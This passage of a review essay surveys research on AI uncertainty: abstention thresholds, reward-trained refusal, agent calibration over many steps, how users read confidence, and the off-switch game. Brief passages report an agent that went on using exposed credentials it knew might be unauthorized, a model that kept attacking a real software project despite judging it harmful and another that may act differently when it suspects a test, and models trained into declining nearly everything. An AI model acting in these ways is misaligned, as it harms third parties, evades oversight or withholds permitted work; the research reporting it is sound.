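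The training was less reliable when the required format left no room for written reasoning. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. On unpredictable questions, most versions still avoided answering, but often by requesting a search that could not reveal the future. One version, trained on a slightly smaller set of cases, answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather, with probabilities on average 18.5 points away from 50%.

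The restrictive format also showed that the model's stated confidence had become less reliable. On questions it could have answered from the data, its stated confidence averaged 84%, but only 57% of its answers were right. Every answer in its training data came with a probability of either 90% or 10%, so the training data contained no examples of moderate confidence.

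## Rules and training that make a system act on its doubt

When a model reports doubt and then ignores it, developers can enforce a rule for acting on that doubt in ordinary software or train the model to follow it. This is the best reply for proponents of honest uncertainty, who can accept Wang and colleagues' finding that models kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, and treat it as an engineering fault. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such methods, which use a model's uncertainty to decide whether it answers, asks, looks something up or stops.

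### A threshold in outside code

The simplest method is a program that releases an answer only if its confidence figure is above a threshold. Moon tested one on the 12 versions of small open models that had barely responded to thresholds in their instructions. Each model answered every question, then judged in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon took the probability that the model gave to "correct" and converted it into a chance of being right, using isotonic regression on marked answers. The table compares this program with the one-line instruction that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain".

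| Threshold | Answered, outside program | Of those, right | Answered, instruction only | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

The program guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers, but not that the answers are good enough. When Moon fitted the conversion to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had declined every question.

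The method also needs answers already marked right or wrong. At the 75% threshold, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The program lost an average of 0.89 points per question when it used the unconverted confidence of the model OLMo 3 7B. Fitting the conversion to 100 marked answers cut the loss to 0.04, and using 200 turned it into a gain of 0.02. Using all 2,540 raised the gain only to 0.04, so a hospital might not need many confirmed cases, provided they resemble its future ones.

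A better confidence estimate can let a system answer more questions with fewer mistakes. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, using four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector released 30.9% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the model's own recalibrated confidence released 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

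The gain only partly carried over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 85%, fewer than 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. The selector still beat the filter on average, but both scored below a program that declines every question. Automatic marking caused some of the apparent errors by rejecting correct answers with unexpected wording. After a partial human review, the selector's score was still slightly below zero.

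### Training the model to decline

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) add the penalty to training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses RiskEval's scoring as the training reward, so the model loses λ points for each wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard mathematics problems for each value of λ. The last two columns below show the results scored with two different penalties.

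| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 | If a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A mild penalty nearly halved the mistakes with almost no loss of right answers. Under the heavy penalty (λ = 10), the model gave about 25 fewer right answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained at λ = 1. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 7 points.

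Severe penalties can also make training unstable. A model trained on logic puzzles at λ = 10 declined 97% of the easy ones early on. It later declined only about 10% of them, while still declining nearly all the hard ones. At λ = 20, the model learned to decline everything.

Developers would rather have one model that adjusts to any penalty than a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, but the combined model responded only weakly to the penalty in its instructions. Moon had a similar difficulty when training OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two corrected this. However, neither version is reliable enough for a clinic, because adding the harmless request "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both answer about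 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5% or less.

Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training compares the reward for each response with the average reward for the model's other responses to the same question. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and a refusal 0, where τ is the requested threshold. If none of the responses is a refusal, raising τ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers every reward by 0.3 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions it sometimes refuses to answer. In 12 training runs covering four versions of the method, they found no consistent benefit from tying the reward to τ.

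The reward must at least score a refusal differently from a mistake. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a right-or-wrong reward quickly drove refusals to nearly zero, while a reward with a separate value for refusals preserved them. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for declining according to how much the model's attempts at the same question agree. This method beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

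The evidence does not show whether training or outside code works better. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, whenever mistakes carried a penalty, their trained models scored higher than a model with a threshold on its stated confidence. Terven and colleagues got clearer gains from a separate selector. Outside code has the practical advantage that an operator can inspect the rule and change the threshold without retraining the model.

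### Asking, looking up and handing over

Declining gives the user nothing, so a system may do better to seek the missing information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that ranks clarifying questions by how much each should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old folder", and four folders fit the description equally well. A yes-or-no question that separates two folders from the other two provides one bit of information. Asking about a single folder provides 0.81 bits on average, so the first question ranks higher. The agent asks it only if the expected gain is worth interrupting the user.

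An agent that is unsure which folder the user meant can't find out by searching the disk, and asking the user doesn't help if the agent needs a fact that the user doesn't know. A single confidence score can't separate these cases, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. The amount of uncertainty, measured in bits, is also an imperfect guide to the consequences of a mistake, since one of the folders might hold the only copy of the user's accounts.

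A system that can look things up usually drafts an answer first, then calls a search engine or another tool if the model's uncertainty about the draft is high. This avoids unnecessary searches, but a model that always gives the same outdated drug dose will appear certain and never trigger a search. Zhang and colleagues add that most methods cover whether to use a tool but not how to handle errors in what it returns.

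Handing a case to a person requires an estimate of how well that person will do. The standard rule refers a case when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose a mistake costs 10 and a doctor's time costs 0.5:

| Scan | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the doctor decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
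| Blurred | 20% | 18% | 2.0 | 2.3 | Model |
| Clear but unusual | 10% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | Doctor |

If a hospital referred scans to a doctor based on a threshold for the model's uncertainty, the blurred scan would be referred first, although the doctor can do little more with it than the model can. To apply the better rule, the hospital must also record its doctors' errors on each kind of scan.

A system can also pass a case to another model when it declines to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues sent mathematics problems first to their most cautious model and then, after each refusal, to one trained with a smaller penalty. The chain was right on 90.0% of problems and averaged only 1.58 attempts per problem. It recovers answers that the cautious model would have withheld, but the last model was trained with no penalty and answers every problem that reaches it, so the chain guesses on the hardest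 ones.

### Why many steps are harder

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a task and each step succeeds 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and one error ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A threshold of 95% would approve every step, yet a third of the tasks would fail.

Errors may not be independent. If they all occurred in the same 2% of tasks, 98% of tasks would succeed. If no two ever occurred in the same task, 20 × 2% = 40% of tasks would contain one and only 60% would succeed. The confidence of 98% in each step is calibrated in both cases. Lin and colleagues give the exact formula for the probability of success, R:

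R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

where λ_t is the chance that step t fails after all the earlier steps have succeeded. The confidence an agent states for a step usually estimates something else, the step's overall chance of success.

ALFWorld is a simulated household where agents carry out tasks such as finding and moving objects. For an agent there based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would reach that point without an error. The actual figure was 62%, because errors clustered in the same runs. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can instead give an estimate that is too high. On chains of four separate questions, calibration errors grew from between 0.16 and 0.20 per question to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain.

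Lin and colleagues also had agents estimate, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. Besides ALFWorld, they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles. The table shows how far the estimates were above or below the actual success rate.

| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 10 points too low | 29 points too high |
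| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 25 points too high | 61 points too high |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 30 points too high | 83 points too high |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 estimates. An ALFWorld agent still working near its limit of 50 steps is likely to fail, because successful runs tend to finish sooner, but the agents did not allow for this. The number of steps taken alone separated successful ALFWorld runs from failed ones much better than the agents' own estimates did. Llama's estimates even tended to be higher in runs that failed. With Gemini on HotpotQA, however, the agent's estimates separated the runs better than the step count did, so developers have to test which signal works for their task.

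A warning must also come early enough to help. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the action at that point was about 85%, so a rule that paused them below 80% would probably have missed most of these errors. The agents recovered in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in 10% or fewer, because recovering used up too many steps.

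### Passing doubt from one step to the next

Suppose an AI system reads a smudged label as drug A with 55% confidence and drug B with 45%, but passes only "the drug is A" to the next step. That step treats A as certain and looks up its dose with 98% confidence. The chance that the patient gets the right dose of the right drug is only about 54%.

Now suppose the patient's records contain evidence that is four times as likely if the drug is B. The chance of A should fall to

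0.55 / (0.55 + 4 × 0.45) ≈ 23%.

A system that receives only "A" has no reason to reconsider it. Passing on "A, 55% sure" would show that the answer is uncertain, but not that B was the alternative. A full written account of the doubts would show both, but such accounts grow with every step and take more computation to read.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a compact numerical record instead. For each candidate answer, the record contains a weight and a summary of the model's internal activity related to that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the weights, in the simplest case by

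new weight ∝ old weight × exp(ρ),

where ρ is positive for candidates that the evidence supports and negative for those it counts against. The system can then switch to B without rereading a long history or generating new reasoning.

The LProp study compared the method with four earlier ones on yes-or-no questions, mathematics and questions that require several facts, using two small models. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by its importance, TRACER looks for signs such as repetition, UProp samples alternative paths, and AUQ stores written explanations and prompts the model to reflect on them. LProp was the most accurate and the best at identifying wrong answers in all eight combinations of model and task. It also used the fewest tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B scored 83% with LProp and 79% with the best alternative. When the 30% of answers that each method rated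 riskiest were discarded, the scores were 92% and 82%.

These results are good, but the test was narrow. It used ordinary questions converted into staged handovers, and three of the four rival methods estimate risk but aren't designed to revise an answer. LProp also keeps its list of candidates fixed. If the drug on the label was C and the first step never listed it, later evidence could at most shift weight to "none of these".

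### Knowing, acting and holding

If a long task turns out to be impossible, an agent should stop and give the reason. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) separates three abilities: recognizing that a task is blocked (know), responding correctly (act), and keeping a sound judgment when someone questions it (hold). The paper cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

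GPT-5.5 was given computer tasks with a hidden or open obstacle, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%), but in just 26 (40.6%) it also avoided inventing a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the correct reason. Some of this gap may come from tasks where the agent sensibly stopped but didn't complete the formal procedure.

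The researchers then left the model unchanged and had an automated search rewrite its harness, the instructions and software that control how it works. When the search rewarded only correct abandonment, the success rate on blocked computer tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But the search had used these same tasks to choose the harness.

In a parallel experiment with customer-service tasks, the harness chosen for abandonment succeeded on 25.0% of new blocked tasks, the same as the original. On new tasks that were possible, it succeeded 28.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the original. A second search also rewarded completing possible tasks. The resulting harness matched the original's 59.4% on those tasks and succeeded on 31.3% of new blocked tasks, only two more out of 32 than the original. None of the harnesses handled any of the 11 new tasks whose obstacle appeared only after work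 had begun.

The agent was better at sticking to its judgments than at acting on them. After one neutral request to reconsider a customer-service task, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgments and abandoned 2.5% of its right ones. More persistent pressure might have had a different effect.

### The price of caution

The customer-service agent that learned to stop lost about half of its useful work. Another drawback is needless questions, which accumulate over long tasks. If an agent asks one at 5% of its steps, it will interrupt somebody during 64% of its 20-step tasks. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would receive about 1,000 needless questions. At two minutes each, answering them would take four people a full working day. As the queue grows, each referral delays the others, so the referral rule should penalize asking more heavily and the agent should refer fewer cases, but a fixed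 threshold doesn't adjust for this.

Stopping can also do harm. The usual threshold of λ/(1 + λ) assumes that declining costs nothing. If stopping costs s points, the agent should continue when its chance of success is at least

(λ − s) / (1 + λ).

If success earns 1 point and failure carries a penalty of 10, a system should act only when it is at least 91% confident of success, assuming there is no penalty for stopping. If stopping carries a penalty of 5, that threshold falls to 45%. The penalty for stopping can change during a task. For example, an agent moving a company's database can safely stop before it deletes anything, but stopping halfway through might leave both copies unusable.

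The probability of failure is not enough to decide when to intervene. Lin and colleagues note that two agents can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would prevent one failure and nothing could prevent the other. They recommend estimating how much each possible intervention would improve the outcome, though researchers have no standard way to do this yet. A cruder precaution is to require permission for whole classes of irreversible action before the task begins, when a refusal disrupts little.

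### When better calibration pays

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses an economic model to ask what knowing a system's local reliability is worth. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the questions it can answer correctly. Between pylons it must interpolate, and longer spans are riskier. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average they experience is

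0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

In the model, using the AI is worth 1 minus a loss that grows with the error and the stakes, and declining to use it is worth 0. For a user who can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres, the expected payoff from using the AI on a span of length X is 1 − X/6. That is 0.67 on a short span and −0.33 on a long one.

| Situation | Use the AI everywhere | Use it only where it is worthwhile | Value of knowing the spans |
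|---|---|---|---|
| Spans of 2 and 8 metres | −0.13 (so decline, for 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Twice as many pylons: spans of 1 and 4 metres | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Twice as many pylons, twice the stakes | −0.13 (so decline, for 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In the first row, a user who can't see the spans should refuse to cross, while one who can see them gains by crossing the short ones. Calibration therefore helps most when a system is too unreliable to trust everywhere but good in places. Once the AI is good enough to use on every span, the user no longer needs to tell them apart. In Gans's full model, span lengths are random, so a few dangerous spans always remain and the value of calibration shrinks but doesn't disappear. Higher stakes restore that value, as the last row shows.

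The result also depends on refusing to cross being harmless. If refusing caused a loss of 0.4, it would be better to cross even the 8-metre spans, because their expected loss is 0.33. The user should then cross every span, so knowing their lengths would not help.

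## What people do with the uncertainty an AI reports

Gans's traveller knows what an 8-metre span means and acts accordingly, but someone who reads "85% confident" under a chatbot's answer may misunderstand the figure, ignore it or give it too much weight. When a person makes the decision, the AI's honesty about its uncertainty helps only to the extent that the person uses that information well.

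### The case for showing both

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argued that an AI should give a human teammate both explanations, to show what it knows, and uncertainty, to show what it doesn't. Together they should produce trust calibration, which means that a person trusts a system as much as it deserves. This is a property of the person, unlike the calibration of a forecast. The paper is about military coalitions, whose analysts may have to use an ally's unfamiliar software with no time to learn its weaknesses.

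In its example, an image classifier identifies enemy vehicles for an analyst. The explanation for one vehicle shows that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so she doubts the answer. A second vehicle has a pattern that was absent from the training data. An explanation might be meaningless here, but the classifier reports high epistemic uncertainty, so she knows not to rely on its answer.

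The first warning works only because the analyst has knowledge of camouflage that the classifier lacks, and only if the explanation is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived" and acknowledge that people reason poorly with probabilities. They also acknowledge that researchers still had to test whether adding uncertainty to explanations improves trust calibration.

### How people read "confidence"

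People disagree about what an AI's confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. If 85% is a calibrated chance of being right, about one in seven answers given with that confidence is wrong, but a user who thinks the chatbot has already checked them has no reason to look for mistakes.

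The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. It came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or none of these. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

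On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence signal therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did, and its effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but percentages produced the lowest initial trust in the experiment.

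Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. They rated their trust in right answers almost two standard deviations higher than in wrong ones. This makes sense, because people who know whether an answer is correct don't need a confidence label as a clue. The result doesn't show that indicators are useless before people know.

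A more serious limitation of the study is that Warren and colleagues paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators carried no information about correctness. Participants also made no decisions. The experiment shows that confidence displays influence people slightly, but not whether an accurate display would help them choose better.

### Agreeing more without judging better

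*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

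AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The larger improvement also doesn't show that people caught the AI's mistakes, because someone can improve simply by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates these two explanations. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, or a written explanation, or both.

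| Display | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate conclusions added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The fullest display led to the most correct decisions, but only because people agreed with the AI more often. They rejected fewer of its mistakes, and they would have been right even more often, 75% of the time, if they had always followed its advice. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would make their decisions worse.

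The separate conclusions could serve as a simple display of uncertainty, since a conflict between them might suggest that the final advice is doubtful. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two conclusions agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Ignoring the disagreement did no harm here, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the conclusions agreed, but it would with a system that is more often wrong when its conclusions conflict.

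People also struggle to overrule an AI when they can see its alternative answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested participants on questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which is too small a rise to distinguish from chance.

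Explaining an AI's uncertainty has also had little visible effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and the groups reported relying on the AI to a similar extent. Participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty made no measurable difference to their confidence.

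Explanations may make people overconfident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose during the task even though the explanations had not improved their accuracy.

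These results are evidence against the hope that explanations and uncertainty will lead ordinary users to well-placed trust. They are weaker evidence about experts, because Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers, and Xu and colleagues recruited online participants, who were right much less often than the AI. By contrast, Tomsett's analyst could correct the classifier because she had knowledge of camouflage that it lacked.

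### A miscalibrated teacher

Calibrating an AI's probabilities can also make them less useful for teaching people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images, seeing the correct answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without seeing answers or predictions.

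The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it to predict the average judgment of skilled people. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over four-fifths of the images. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. This means the typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The other groups' errors barely changed. The group shown cautious probabilities improved by 0.026 more than the group shown calibrated probabilities and by 0.021 more than the group shown labels,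 and both 95% intervals exclude zero.

The researchers also fitted a curve relating people's stated probabilities to the real frequencies. If we ignore a small general bias, when people in the cautious group gave a cell a 90% chance of being a blast before seeing the AI, about 65% of those cells were blasts. By the test, the figure was about 77%, so they were still overconfident, but much less so.

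These novices were right only about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their initial estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated display showed them a level of certainty that the AI's accuracy justified but their own did not. The cautious display described the AI less accurately but gave the novices a better example to follow. A developer who chose a display only by its calibration error would have picked the recalibrated one, with an error of 0.005 instead of 0.036, and the novices would have become no better calibrated.

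They learned to be more cautious in general. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, and the researchers found no sign that the cautious group had become better at telling which cells were difficult. The experiment covered one visual task in one session, so the effect may not last. Nobody has tested whether people would learn the same caution from a calibrated AI that was right only 70% of the time.

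The best display for learning may be the wrong one for making decisions with the AI's help. The paper cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI expressed more extreme confidence, because they trusted it more. People may learn best from an AI that understates its certainty and decide best with one that overstates it, so calibration can't be the only target. Either change would make the report less honest. The researchers recommend always giving users access to the calibrated probability and openly labelling any figure adjusted for teaching.

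### Testing uncertainty on users

Researchers who develop uncertainty methods for language models usually say they want to help people decide when to trust an answer. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 such methods and the 22 benchmarks most often used to test them. They found that only six benchmarks had a meaningful connection to a task someone might want a model's help with. They point out, for example, that people who need the answers to TriviaQA's questions are probably in a contest that forbids chatbots. None of the 22 involved harmful consequences for a bad decision, and only one deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty. Of the 19 methods that learned from example data, researchers had tested only ten on data unlike those examples.

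Devic and colleagues want studies that compare people who see an AI's advice with its uncertainty, people who see the same advice without it, and people with no AI. Comparing the first two groups shows what the uncertainty adds. They also want researchers to check whether a lower expected calibration error or Brier score leads users to make better decisions. Few studies of language models have checked this.

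They answer two objections. The first is that technical work should come before studies of users. They reply that research on explanations began that way, and that years passed before experiments showed that explanations can sometimes make people's decisions worse. The second is that human studies are slow and expensive. They reply that a failed product can lose more, and give the example of Epic's sepsis warning tool, which performed poorly in use. Separately, the way it was implemented left clinicians with so little trust in it that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

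This is a fair criticism of methods meant for human readers. Devic and colleagues exclude autonomous agents, and a program that applies a threshold can use a percentage directly. The mathematical guarantees for calibration still hold for anyone who takes the best action for each forecast, but the experiments suggest that people often don't.

### Better displays and practice

Defenders of uncertainty displays can reply that people need practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. After each judgment, they were told whether they had been correct. The AI was right half the time. For some people its confidence was systematically too high or too low, and for others it was reversed, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

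| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first ten | Correct judgments, last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI learned to discount its figures and eventually did as well as those with the standard one. Swap regret measures this kind of reinterpretation. If users can learn to do this, an AI's general overconfidence matters less than whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. People found it much harder to adjust to reversed confidence. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 judgments, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

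The task was unusually easy to learn from. Ideal use of the AI's confidence would have given 97% accuracy, far more than the signals from language models usually allow. Participants were asked which colour had more dots, but the numbers were secretly equal, so they had no useful opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A doctor, by contrast, has her own opinion about a patient and may not find out for months, or ever, whether it was right.

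Better displays could help as well. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a confidence figure means and marking the least certain parts of an answer. They also cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. Tomsett and colleagues point to evidence that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, so "7 in 10 patients like this" might work better than "70%". Mishra and colleagues propose showing separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability.

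Xu and colleagues tested a more ambitious design, in which GPT-5-mini divided each hard question into smaller ones, passed those it had low confidence in to people, and combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy was higher than that of people working unaided by 25 percentage points on a reading test, 18 on very hard expert questions and 10 on factual questions that required a search. It did not improve on detecting deception. The tests used few questions, and the model supplied many of the partial answers, so the gains may not be due entirely to the people. Still, the results suggest that giving someone a smaller question can help more than giving them a confidence score for the whole answer.

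### Problems without a known right answer

Practice requires feedback, which requires an answer that somebody can check. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration suits only "small-world" problems, in which the decision maker knows the options and their possible consequences. In "large-world" problems, some options or consequences are unknown, and people may not be sure what they want.

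They give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. By the usual standard, his trust was well placed, because the AI was right about the distance. But neither the hiker nor the AI had considered whether the shorter path was better, or whether he should wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

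Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision. The first is which option to choose. The second is how to choose it, for example by following a rule, waiting for more information or delegating to an AI. The third is what the goals and options are. Trust calibration helps with one question at the second level, whether to delegate to this particular AI. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people with the other questions too, including by helping them work out what is uncertain. Advice can also change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging that advice.

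One objection is that researchers could define appropriate trust more rigorously, as Guo and colleagues have done using statistical decision theory, with known payoffs and a user who updates beliefs rationally. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only after someone has defined the problem. They instead judge a decision by how the person reached it, but admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success on that basis.

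Their paper contains no experiment, and better forecasts could address part of the hiker's problem. The AI could have estimated the risk of injury on each path and of staying put. But the hiker or the AI would first have had to think of asking for those estimates, and the hiker would still have had to decide how much risk an earlier arrival was worth. The eye clinic has both kinds of problem. A doctor can learn how far to trust the system's 70% from later tests that show whether patients had the disease, but no test will show whether an elderly patient should accept the risks of surgery to keep her sight for reading.

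## Uncertainty about goals, and the harms that honest forecasts do not prevent

The elderly patient's choice depends on what she values, which no forecast can supply. Forecasts also don't determine what an AI system, or whoever controls it, should aim for, so a calibrated forecaster can serve a harmful goal as well as a good one.

Suppose a fraudster has a list of 10,000 people, 200 of whom would fall for a scam, and has time to phone 100 of them. Phoning at random would find about two victims. If a calibrated forecaster gave 200 people on the list a 40% risk, phoning 100 of those people would find about 40. The forecasts would be equally honest whether the fraudster used them or a bank used them to warn the same people. Foster and Vohra's guarantee for calibrated forecasts holds for every possible set of payoffs, including the fraudster's.

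Better forecasts can also make a system with its own goals more dangerous. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) points out that two agents with the same goal can pose very different risks if one is better at modelling its environment, including the people who control it. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by giving Scientist AI no goals, though their guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse.

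A system can correctly judge that an action is harmful and still take it. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated replays of that test for the UK AI Security Institute and reported the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In the replays, the model often continued the attack even where, asked separately, it said that this would harm real people. Five of the six other models they analysed often did the same, while Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often recognized that it might be in a test. A guardrail that put the same question before each action might have blocked many of these simulated attacks.

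### The off-switch game

Some researchers would extend honest uncertainty to the machine's goal. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action. It can act without permission, disabling its off switch if necessary, or it can switch itself off. It can also defer, by telling the human its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only she knows whether the action is good for her.

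Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The expected values are:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching off: 0

Deferring to a human who always chooses correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. They compare this to the decision theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

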